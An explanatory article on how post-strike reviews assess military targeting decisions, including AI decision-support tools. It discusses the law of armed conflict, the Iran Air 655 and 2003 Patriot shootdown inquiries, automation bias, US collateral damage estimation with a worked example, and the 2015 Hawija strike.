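# Reviewing AI targeting decisions after a strike when the facts are disputed

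## What a review of a strike has to establish

A post-strike review is an inquiry into a past military attack. The attacking force usually conducts it, though courts, parliaments, United Nations bodies, journalists and human rights groups do similar work from outside. The review examines a targeting decision, which is the choice to attack a particular building, vehicle or person with a particular weapon at a particular time. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of the work behind such choices, so a reviewer may have to account for its output as well as what people saw and thought.

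Reviewers check the decision against the ground truth, meaning the facts on which a targeting judgment depends, such as who was at the target and whether the attacker could lawfully attack them. Ground truth is contested when the parties disagree about those facts and no authority that both sides accept has ruled on them. For example, the air force may say that four people at the target were fighters, while the village says they were farmers. Such disputes are common in war, partly because the attacker rarely controls the site afterwards and the people who do control it have their own stake in the account.

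### One strike, from nomination to damage report

*Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018), a set of lecture slides, includes a sample target card for a headquarters in Libya belonging to forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi. The weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. The intelligence comes from human sources and intercepted signals, and the stated aim is to weaken those forces' ability to attack civilians in Tripoli. The card gives two figures beside the estimate of civilian harm, D:250 and N:12, apparently the casualties to expect by day and by night. Its last line restricts the attack to night.

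*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out the American process for getting from an idea to such a card, and from the card to a strike. The process begins when someone nominates an object or a person as a potential target, and the staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, legal notes and planning data. Even at this stage, software that sifts satellite images, drone video or phone data can flag candidates or rank the ones that analysts have found.

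A board then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fight). Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Intelligence agencies outside the command check only some targets, a step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting as optional and reserve it for targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterised or may have civilian as well as military uses, because they think vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. An agency's doubts about a target do not bind the commander.

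Specialists next match a weapon to the target and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm the strike may do to civilians and civilian objects. Software can do much of the calculation, using the weapon, the surroundings and assumptions about how many people are nearby. The commander, advised by a lawyer, then approves or refuses the target, and refers it to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected harm exceeds a level fixed for the region. Under the doctrine, nobody may decide on casualty figures alone. On the Libyan card, though, the figures are clearly why the attack was set for night. If the bomb had fallen at noon, a reviewer could have found a serious breach of the approval without resolving any dispute about who died.

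Before releasing the weapon, the attacker needs positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object or person is a lawful target. For a headquarters, this mostly means confirming that the building is still what the target file describes. A moving car may be found and attacked within minutes, and the doctrine allows the file on such a target to contain less information. Image-recognition software can label and track the car, other programs can suggest which aircraft should attack, and software may also guide the weapon to the target.

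Battle damage assessment comes last. Analysts send a first report within an hour or two of receiving information, usually saying whether the strike hit or missed based on a single source, and a fuller one after four to six hours. They grade physical damage to a building as light, moderate or severe, depending on how much of it is damaged, and label their confidence confirmed, probable or possible. They are supposed to report collateral damage too. Where they have no data on a target, they may enter a prediction based on the weapon's past performance and update it later. That makes sense for a commander who needs a running picture of the campaign, but a reviewer reading the file a year later has to be careful, because what looks like a record of success may be a prediction that nobody updated.

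### A weapon that chooses and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who decide whether to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, classes Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area before it strikes, as an autonomous weapon and deals with targeting software separately.

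Where a reviewer should look for the human choice depends on whether the system was an autonomous weapon or a decision-support tool. If it was an autonomous weapon, someone activated it at a certain place and time, and the inquiry has to establish what that person expected it to attack and what its sensors then detected. With decision support, a person approved a particular target, and it is hard to find out how much thought they gave it.

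The main American example of decision support is the Maven Smart System, the US military's principal AI-enabled targeting platform, built by the software company Palantir. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video and how operators, by experimenting, came to use it for targeting. They object that a legal review of the original tool may not cover the later use. Human Rights Watch notes that by 2026 US forces were reportedly using Maven with Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, to identify priority targets in Iran and help select the munitions.

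A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines an officer who receives a target recommendation from a partner country's model at 2.47 in the morning. The model's confidence is 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal adviser, and neither can audit the model. The strike goes well, but the officer spends the next six months wondering what standard the decision had met. Assaad and Dorsey take the orthodox legal view that a commander remains responsible whatever technology is in use. A reviewer can use that view to identify who must answer for the strike, but it is much less help in reconstructing what that person understood in ninety seconds.

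### Four questions, and two disputed intentions

Reviewers may want to know what happened, what information the people and machines had, whether the decision was reasonable given that information, and what the people involved intended. Much public argument about strikes comes from people answering one of these questions and claiming to have answered another.

Investigators establish what happened from craters, weapon fragments, bodies, hospital registers, satellite pictures and witnesses. Outsiders can often get this evidence, and sometimes gather it better than the attacker, who may never visit the site. The evidence of what the attacker's staff had on screen is the drone video, the chat messages, the target folder, the software's output and the provenance of each item (its recorded origin, date and change history). Nearly all of it belongs to the attacker. An outside investigator can therefore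 prove beyond reasonable dispute that a house held a family and still not know whether the staff had a picture of children in the yard.

Whether the decision was reasonable is a judgment, and two honest reviewers with identical files can disagree about it. Reviewers do not always need to establish everything that happened before they make that judgment. If the staff skipped a check they had time to make, the decision was bad no matter who was inside the target.

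Intention is harder because there are two of them to establish. One belongs to the people struck. Under American rules of engagement, forces may act in self-defence against hostile intent, roughly the threat of an imminent attack, before anyone has fired. They have to infer it from behaviour: a man digging beside a road at night, a driver who does not slow down. The inference may be wrong, and the person who could best correct it is often dead. (Hostile intent matters less where the target is a member of the enemy's armed forces. The law generally allows an attack on a soldier who is asleep, and then the dispute is about membership.)

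A review also has to consider the attacker's intention. The attacker may have honestly mistaken civilians for fighters, recklessly gone ahead despite knowing there was a serious risk that they were civilians, or meant to kill civilians. The physical damage can be the same in all three cases, but a criminal court has to decide between them. In the *Galić* case of 2003, on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but mere negligence could not. Software has no intentions, but reviewers can examine the state of mind of the people who set its thresholds, chose its data, or kept using it after learning of its errors.

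### The rules, and the commander who has to apply them

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, govern the choice of target. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, and never civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Queguiner's study of precautions for the *International Review of the Red Cross* relies mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States never ratified the treaty but is still subject to customary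 law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that customary law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities, which apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

Some disputes that look factual are actually about these rules. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, or current or planned use by the enemy contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it brings a definite advantage at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff read this to include objects that sustain a war effort as well as objects used to fight. Many lawyers elsewhere reject that reading. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about an oil depot whose sales pay an army's wages but disagree on whether bombing it would be lawful.

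Legally, a commander must be judged on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what came out later. In a well-known precedent, an American tribunal at Nuremberg in 1948 cleared General Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway, because he had honestly expected a Soviet pursuit that never came.

Suppose two commanders each bomb a warehouse. The first has three independent sources reporting that rockets are stored there and two days of drone video showing no civilians, and schedules the attack before dawn. But a family has been hiding in the cellar since before the drone arrived, and nine people die. The second commander approves a software recommendation in twenty seconds. Nobody has looked at the building in the two years before the strike, but it happens to be empty and no one is hurt. Given the information available to each commander, only the first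 decision was reasonable. Yet reviewers who start from deaths will investigate the first commander and never learn about the second.

The rule is open to abuse if "available" means only what the commander happened to look at. Read together with the duty to verify, it must also cover what the staff would have found through feasible checks. The wording the Pentagon adopted in 2023 has a somewhat different emphasis. According to a post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The presumption is a starting point for good-faith judgment, and the Department of Defense also referred to good-faith assessments when it announced the change. A second post in the series notes that the manual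 had earlier warned against such a presumption because it might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that the change matters little because the old text had already come close to stating the presumption.

That may well be right about the presumption, but good faith is more of a problem for a reviewer. Taken literally, it would excuse an honest but careless commander, who would fail a test based on what a reasonable commander would have done.

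AI intensifies the dispute over what was feasible. Human Rights Watch contends that an attacker who chooses a faster method of war cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. A defender of fast targeting would reply that feasibility has always depended on circumstances, and that a slow attacker loses targets and sometimes soldiers. Human Rights Watch's argument seems strongest for a fixed building on a list drawn up in advance, where the only time pressure comes from the attacker's own schedule, and weaker for a missile launcher that is about to fire.

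A reviewer also cannot settle the matter by comparing a machine's confidence score with a required level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that the law sets one fixed threshold of certainty for an attack. In their view, such a threshold fits neither targeting practice nor the balance the law is meant to achieve. Even if a threshold existed, the 0.94 on the Australian officer's screen might not measure the certainty it required. The score may only indicate how likely it is that an object is a certain type of truck, which does not establish who is driving it or why.

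### Kinds of review

People use the word "investigation" for at least six activities with different aims and rules of evidence. The standards below are typical and mostly American, and practice varies.

| Kind of review | Purpose | Standard of proof | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | To learn whether the attack had its intended effect | No legal standard; analysts grade their confidence | Normally secret |
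| After-action review | To help a unit learn from its own operation, without blame | None | Internal |
| Civilian casualty assessment | To check whether a report that the military harmed civilians is credible | More likely than not | Sometimes a short public summary |
| Administrative inquiry | To establish facts and causes and recommend changes or discipline | The greater weight of the evidence | Sometimes a redacted report |
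| Criminal investigation | To decide whether to prosecute someone | Suspicion to begin; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Closed files, usually an open trial |
| Outside inquiry | To establish facts and press for a remedy | Varies; UN commissions often use "reasonable grounds to believe" | Usually public |

Because standards of proof differ, a UN commission can find reasonable grounds to believe that a strike was unlawful while a prosecutor declines to charge anyone on the same evidence, and both can be right. The purposes of reviews can also conflict. An after-action review depends on soldiers admitting what they got wrong, and they will admit less if they expect the notes to reach a prosecutor. A damage assessment that mentions no civilian harm is weak evidence that none occurred, because the assessors were mainly looking for something else, often from the air and within hours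 of the strike.

### The duty to investigate

States have a legal duty to investigate some strikes, but the treaties give little detail about it. The Geneva Conventions require states to punish grave breaches, the most serious violations, which they cannot do without investigating. Lawyers infer a duty to investigate other violations from treaty language about repressing or suppressing them. In 2019, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security introduced a set of guidelines on the subject and described anything beyond this general, inferred duty as "sorely lacking".

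The *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law) cover everything from recording information and identifying the incidents that need investigation to the structure and procedure of the investigating body. The Geneva Academy, a research institute for humanitarian law and human rights, began work on them in 2014, and the International Committee of the Red Cross joined in 2017. The 16 guidelines and their commentary combine law with policy and good practice and allow for different legal and military systems, so a government that departs from one of the guidelines has not necessarily broken the law. They call for a criminal investigation where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. An administrative investigation may be enough for other possible violations.

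Under this scheme, the duty to investigate depends on a suspected violation, and civilian deaths are not in themselves a violation. A military can therefore acknowledge that it killed civilians and say, sometimes correctly, that it has nothing to investigate. But whether there are grounds for suspicion usually depends on what information the staff and their software had, and someone has to open the files to find that out. Recording information, the guidelines' starting point, is therefore important. If nobody saved the video, the target folder or the machine's recommendation at the time, a later investigator may be unable to tell a reasonable mistake from a reckless one.

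## Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003: machine records against human memory

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the radar track and many of the crew's button presses, and two days later a courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia. Investigators could then check what the crew remembered against what the ship had detected, which is rarely possible after a strike.

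The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once, but the crew had to identify their type. The captain had to turn a key before the missiles could fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. He was on the staff of Central Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in the Gulf, so he was reviewing his own command. His findings, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), include a minute-by-minute timeline. He underlined whatever came from the tapes so that readers could separate it from what witnesses recalled.

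### The seven minutes before the launch

The Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were in a gun battle with small boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been firing for about four minutes, when Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airfield, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there the week before. Under standing orders, US ships had to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator on the Vincennes gave the Airbus that label.

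Warships also use IFF (identification friend or foe), sending out radio queries that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is purely military. About three minutes after take-off, the operator in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen in front of the captain and his advisers. The label now looked like something the combat system had established, although it came from one man's reading of a small display.

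Not everyone believed the aircraft was hostile. One officer saw it climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the frigate Sides, some 18 nautical miles away, at least two men thought the aircraft was the regular civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship.

The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, and nobody answered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later called the airliner's silence negligent. Fogarty thought the pilot had probably been too busy with the climb to monitor the distress channel, and said the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

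Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the aircraft reached that distance. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, the operator coordinating tactical information began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers turned the key at 10:24:05. The missiles hit 38 seconds later.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's systems recorded |
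|---|---|---|
| Altitude around launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760, and no Mode II |
| Flight path | Off its route and moving into an attack position | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, just over 3 miles from the centre |

The crew's version was the official one at first. The Vincennes' written report that evening repeated the wrong altitude, speed and code. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

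### How Fogarty explained the gap

The operator's reading of a military code has a fairly convincing explanation. His readout picked up replies only from a distance he had to set by hand. He selected the Airbus as it took off, then left the setting on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered. If so, the reading was genuine, but the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft. The ship's main computer never linked the code to the Airbus. Fogarty recommended changing the equipment so that the setting would follow the selected aircraft, which is a reason not to blame the operator for the whole mistake.

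Fogarty had more trouble explaining the altitude. The operator reported that the aircraft was descending, while his console showed it climbing. Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. He drew heavily on their theory of "scenario fulfillment", in which the operator had become convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also suggested that the operator might simply have called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or mixed up the two figures on his screen. Crowe called it the most puzzling mistake of all. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but he was not sure they had reached that conclusion independently.

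The tapes show how some of the false memories could have formed. The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. Another operator, who had been broadcasting the warnings on the military channel, told the inquiry that he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. But the recorded warnings on that channel gave altitudes of 4,000, then 7,000, then 9,000 feet, so he had apparently been reading out the climb himself.

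A change of track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first gave the Airbus the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. Three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131. Someone may still have asked about the airliner by its old number, though the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

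### What the recordings left open

The tapes preserved what most operators did at their consoles, including one man pressing the same button more than twenty times while an inexperienced officer failed to complete the firing sequence. But technicians could not extract the data for the three most important positions, those of the captain, the officer directing the ship's weapons and the captain's adviser on air defence. Nobody can tell from the recordings what these men had called up on their own screens, and the large displays did not show altitude.

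The console in front of the captain's adviser showed the correct altitude, but he told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that a quick look at the console would have exposed the error, and that the adviser's last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive. Both men had the same tapes, but they disagreed about what Rogers would have done if he had been told the truth, which no recording could show.

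Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable. He judged Rogers on the information "available to and used by" him, and found that Rogers had acted prudently in the few minutes he had. This wording leaves out information that was available on the ship but that Rogers did not use. Fogarty himself wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the combat system's data. Crist and Crowe also supported the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer for not properly verifying what he passed to Rogers. Crist had imposed an administrative censure, but a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered him to withdraw it.

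The radar data were even less help in explaining why the ship was there. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, but he did not say when or criticize the ship for it, although the ship had been telling the airliner that it was in international waters. American rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into foreign waters if they still posed an imminent threat. The rule therefore applied only if the boats had started the fight and were still dangerous. On both points Fogarty relied largely on American witnesses, including the crew of the ship's helicopter, who said that the boats had fired at them.

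*The Fog of War*, a later account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, says that before that day the Vincennes was known as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Captain Rogers handled it aggressively, and that he had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role. This does not prove that he provoked the battle, but it shows why an inquiry's starting point matters. Fogarty could find a decision made at 10.24 reasonable without deciding whether a more cautious captain would have been in that position.

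In pleadings filed at the International Court of Justice in 1992, Iran described the attack as part of a deliberate American policy of helping Iraq in its war with Iran and provoking Iran. It accused the ship and its helicopter of entering Iranian waters to commit aggression, and complained that the American account kept changing. One example it gave was the claim that US forces had gone to help a neutral merchant ship. Fogarty's findings partly support Iran, since they record that no merchant ship asked for help that morning.

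Iran had brought the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989 under two aviation treaties, and the following year it also invoked a treaty of friendship with the United States. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, had treated the attack as an accident caused by misidentification, and Iran wanted the court to overturn that decision. The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence and that the court had no jurisdiction. In February 1996 the two governments told the court that they had settled, and it removed the case from its list without ruling on the facts (International Court of Justice, 1996).

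Under its *Settlement Agreement* with Iran, the United States paid $131.8 million to close this case and several unrelated claims. Of that, $61.8 million went to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim. The agreement repeated the American expression of "deep regret" and provided that it would not serve as a legal precedent.

### Two aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

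Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an IFF query. Its definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado fitted this definition when it began descending towards the airfield, and the Patriot crew saw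 the symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

The crew had about one minute and very little information to check the computer's classification against. They sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so the silence provided little independent confirmation. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the code would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

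The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. It also blamed the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

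In early April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns, but its full report is classified. The short public summary does not explain how the system made this mistake or what the operators could have checked, and it says there was often too little data to identify the incidents' exact causes.

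The board did identify three general problems. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units could not reliably share what they were tracking, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also worked largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software, an arrangement designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five.

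### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. It is strongest where checking is slow and the machine is usually right, because a person who has seen a hundred correct outputs has little reason to examine the next one closely.

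The Tornado shootdown is often used as the standard example of automation bias, and the training the British board described was very likely to produce it. It is less clear that the individual operators were biased. To show that, a reviewer needs evidence that they had a reason to doubt the machine and time to act on it. This crew had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and a minute to act. Accepting the classification may have been sensible, even though the Army had been unwise to leave them with so little other information.

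On the Vincennes, people misread or ignored correct tracking data, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns they accepted the computer's incorrect output. Fogarty thought the Vincennes's captain might have held fire if he had relied on the computer alone, while the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a human check is useful only if the person has information the machine did not use, or at least looks at the machine's data afresh. The adviser on the Vincennes did not look at the data, and the Patriot crew had almost nothing else to look at. For a reviewer, a person's approval of an attack is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it.

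Investigators in both cases could also start from a known error and work backwards, because there was no serious dispute about what the missiles had hit. By the afternoon of 3 July 1988 the US Navy knew that an Iranian airliner was overdue in Dubai. Nobody seriously maintained afterwards that the aircraft had been an F-14, even though the American and Iranian governments were enemies and never agreed on the blame. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage and flight recorder, and the victims were on the same side as the people who shot them down.

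Altitude and transponder codes have correct values that a machine can record, and modern logging requirements would preserve more data of this kind. After a ground strike, however, the argument is often about whether a man beside a truck belonged to an armed group, which a sensor cannot measure. Investigators may have hours of clear video of him and still disagree years later.

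## Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2017: what a collateral damage estimate records

A collateral damage estimate records the civilian harm that the attackers expected, so a reviewer who has it does not have to rely on anyone's memory. The tapes from the Vincennes were useful in the same way, but they recorded what an airliner did, while an estimate is worked out from assumptions about a place the staff may have seen only from the air.

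The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain the calculation in their 2015 instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B). The trade publication Defense Daily reports that its successor is classified, so the current method may differ in detail.

### From the no-strike list to a radius on a map

Each regional command keeps its own no-strike list. In the 2009 edition of *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, the Joint Chiefs required a command to take a site off the list before attacking it and to record the date and the reason. They made exceptions for troops under fire from the site and for urgent targets that intelligence had confirmed as hostile. The list contains only sites that someone has entered, so an analyst must also search recent images for other civilian buildings. In 2009 those images could be no more than 90 days old, or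 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

The analyst also confirms that someone else has positively identified the target, so an analyst can calculate the estimate correctly for the wrong building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

The analyst next draws a circle around the target. Its radius is the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the weapon poses more than an accepted level of risk to civilians. This distance allows for blast, fragments, the weapon's inaccuracy and errors in the target's coordinates. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, the analyst rates the risk "low" and stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and repeats the check with a more specific weapon, which usually means a smaller circle and more restrictions on the attack.

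| Level | What the analyst assumes | Restrictions if the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | None |
| 2 | A guided weapon of no particular type | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuze |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead, normally with a delayed fuze |
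| 5 | Some civilian harm is likely, so the analyst counts casualties | The chosen weapon, and sometimes the time of day |

At the first three levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10 per cent chance that someone standing unprotected in the open will be seriously wounded. At Level 4, the test is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings. The reasoning is that a buried explosion throws out fewer fragments and that most civilians will be indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing wall.

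Planners can reduce the risk in other ways, though these often have drawbacks. A bomb that bursts in the air, for example, does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outside. Planners can also move the aim point, change the direction of the attack or account for a solid building in the way of the blast. Some targets must go to Level 5 however small the circle is, including those that also serve civilians and those where the enemy is holding people as human shields.

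### A worked example

At Level 5 the analyst makes this calculation for each building the weapon may affect:

expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical densities for homes, schools, factories and so on by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half.

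In this invented example, the target is a bomb workshop with a furniture factory next door and a block of flats further along the street. A school is inside the Level 1 circle, but it is outside the smaller circle that applies once the planners choose a small guided bomb with a delayed fuze. The factory and part of the block of flats are still inside the smaller circle.

| | Furniture factory | Block of flats |
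|---|---|---|
| Total floor area (sq ft) | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Share inside the circle | 100% | 40% |
| Affected area (sq ft) | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | 3 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
| Casualty factor | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Expected casualties, day / night | 12 / 0 | 3 / 7.5 |

The total is 15 casualties by day and 7.5 by night, which the analyst rounds up to 8. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared these totals with the cutoff value, the number of civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. If the cutoff was 10, this strike would be "5 Low" with the restriction "night attack only". It would have needed higher approval only if both totals had been above 10. "Low" is misleading to an outsider, since the staff expect the strike to kill or injure eight civilians.

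The Pentagon dropped the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that such a number was useful because it made commanders discuss what civilian harm they would accept. Some commanders had seen it as an obstacle to strikes they wanted to carry out.

Suppose that twelve people who have fled fighting elsewhere are sleeping in the furniture factory. If the analyst knows about them, the night total rises to 19.5, which rounds up to 20, and the strike needs higher approval. If the analyst doesn't know, the table still gives zero for a factory at night and the total is still 8. The analyst has followed the method correctly in both cases, so a reviewer who only checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with either worksheet.

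### What the calculation leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that collateral damage estimates do not "in any way constitute ground truth", and that nobody should present them as a precise casualty count. The calculation assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. Planners should still allow for foreseeable crowds, such as those at a football match.

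The December 2015 instruction also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off something at the target, such as stored weapons or fuel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage. They tell commanders to consider the extra risk but give them no way to quantify it. Their 2009 list of exclusions already included unpredictable passers-by, but not secondary explosions.

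This omission can matter more than everything the worksheet includes. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the quantity of explosive. If the workshop in the example held 64 times as much explosive as the bomb, the damage would reach about four times as far and cover about 16 times the area. The school would be back inside the circle, along with many buildings the analyst had never looked at.

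An estimate can also go out of date within the time allowed for using it. Just Security describes another Dutch strike on a building in which the coalition expected to find members of Islamic State. They had apparently left before the attack, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. Nobody in the building survived. US Central Command had made its estimate seven weeks earlier, within the coalition's time limit.

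When time is short, aircrew or controllers on the ground can make a rougher "field" estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method and want someone to write it down for later review. For a formal estimate, the analyst must record the assumptions in the electronic target folder. Those notes are often more useful to a reviewer than the total, because they show what the analyst believed about the buildings and the people in them.

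### The bomb factory at Hawija

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the group was making car bombs. The Netherlands had approved the strike after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, as DutchNews reported in *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

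The explosives in the factory blew up and devastated the surrounding area. *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, from the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News, describes destroyed homes, factories and government buildings. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. *Committee Sorgdrager*, from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the figure at 85 or more. PAX and its partners had interviewed 119 people directly affected by the strike and visited Hawija several times. Both figures are minimums, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but ten years later there was still no agreed number.

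In 2020 the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, explained that the factory had contained more explosives than expected, according to DutchNews (2020). This may well be true, but it does not show that the expectation was reasonable. The coalition attacked the building because Islamic State was filling vehicles with explosives there. The thing that made the factory worth bombing was therefore also the main danger to the neighbours, and the standard method had no way of calculating that danger. (The edition in force that night dated from October 2012, so the explicit exclusion of December 2015 does not prove what the Hawija planners had in front of them.)

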